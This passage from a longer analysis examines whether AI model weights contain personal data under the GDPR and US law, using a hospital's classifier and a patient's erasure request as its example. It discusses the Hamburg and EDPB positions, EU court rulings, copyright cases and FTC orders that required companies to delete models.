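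Under Article 7, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so the hospital acted lawfully when it trained on the scan while the man consented. If the weights contain none of his personal data, the hospital stopped using his data when it deleted the scan. If they do contain his data, storing the classifier counts as processing that data, and the hospital needs a legal basis for as long as it keeps the classifier.

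### When weights are personal data

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numbers that describe general relations between tokens, and in the authority's view these numbers no longer link to an individual. It concluded that storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, so people can demand erasure only from the model's inputs and outputs, not from the model itself. The authority accepted that attacks can sometimes extract training data but thought that they may require disproportionate effort. It also concluded that unlawful training doesn't by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

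In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB lists membership inference and reconstruction among the attacks that an organisation should test its model against. It expects the organisation to document the results, so the burden of proof falls on the hospital.

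The two positions disagree more about the facts than about the law. Both accept that information a person could realistically recover from a model can be personal data. The Hamburg paper relies on extraction being rare and laborious. The tests of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages showed that this is true for most records, but the paper generalizes from those records to all language models. The postcodes show that a model can hold a precise fact about one person, so the case-by-case test fits the evidence better. The Hamburg argument is also hard to apply to a prototype based on a single patient's scan.

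Whether a file counts as personal data may depend on who holds it. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The test is whether the party concerned can reasonably identify the person. The hospital can use its archive to match a feature vector to a name, but a partner with only the classifier might be unable to, unless it had treated the same man.

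In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR, as part of a package called the digital omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this change. The package would also allow some use of sensitive data, such as health data, in developing AI. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove any they found in a training set or in the model itself. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching others, so a developer whose model leaks such data could rely on a filter. This wording implies that a model can contain personal data, which the Hamburg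 paper denied. The proposal will not bind hospitals unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

Copyright courts have also disagreed on a closely related question, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights do not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they had memorised and could reproduce. Neither ruling interprets the GDPR, but the Munich court, much like the EDPB, based its reasoning on what a user could extract from the model.

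### American orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, and HIPAA, the main health privacy law, does not give patients one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has still made companies destroy models, using its powers to act against unfair or deceptive practices and to enforce a law on children's data.

In the Alexa case of 2023, the FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and kept written transcripts after parents had asked for deletion. The recordings were useful for training Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Amazon disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement barred it from creating or improving products with data that customers had asked it to delete. Unlike some other settlements, it did not require Amazon to destroy models it had already trained.

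| Company and year | Main allegation | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app, 2021 | Kept photos from closed accounts and used customers' photos to develop face recognition | The photos, face embeddings made without consent, and the resulting models |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collected children's data without parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
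| Ring, a doorbell camera maker, 2023 | Let staff view private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

A face embedding is a feature vector computed from a face, so the Everalbum order covered the kind of data that exemplar-free methods keep. Everalbum could not have complied by deleting the photographs and keeping the vectors. But the orders don't establish that a model is personal data. The FTC treated the models as gains from misconduct, and the settlements bind only the companies that signed them. A hospital that trained its model lawfully and kept its promises would face little risk from cases like these.

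Two later rules go further. Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which is close to the EDPB's test. The law exempts much medical data. In 2025 the FTC amended its rule on children's data to forbid keeping them indefinitely, and companies had until April 2026 to comply.

### When deleting the scans is enough

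Deleting the training copies satisfies the storage limit for the scans. It settles the man's request only if the classifier and the stored summaries also pass the EDPB's test. An average over 5,000 patients could well pass, and so could a classifier trained with a strict differential privacy guarantee. A file of individual feature vectors would fail, and so would captions detailed enough to single out one patient. A prototype of a single patient fails for anyone who can link it to him.

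The classifier's weights are the difficult case, and the result depends on how the hospital tests them. The right to erasure belongs to individuals, so an average AUC close to 50% is not enough, and the hospital should test the man's own scan before deleting its last copy. If anyone with access to the classifier can identify him from it, that release contains his data, even if it is anonymous with respect to nearly everyone else. The EDPB's approach also takes access into account, so a classifier that only the hospital's own doctors can query may count as anonymous even if it would not when partners hold it as a file.

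If the classifier fails, retraining is the only remedy with solid evidence, and it requires other people's scans. This gives some support to Verwimp and colleagues' case for keeping old data, but it is a weak legal argument. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that no longer needs to identify people doesn't have to keep extra information about them just to comply with the regulation. Storing 20,000 patients' scans for years in case one of them asks to be removed would be hard to reconcile with limiting storage. France's data protection authority accepted in February 2025 that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a model, but a hospital that chose a design it could not correct would be poorly placed to rely on this.

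Because the hospital's medical archive still holds the scans, it could delete the training store every quarter and, if a request made it necessary, rebuild the training set from the archive without the man's scan. A company that collects data only for training could not do this. The hospital would need a legal basis for training on archived scans, and it would have to leave out patients who had refused consent. Under the EDPB's opinion, authorities can order the deletion of a whole model where a lesser measure cannot repair unlawful training. A company with no archive and no working unlearning method would then have to withdraw its model.
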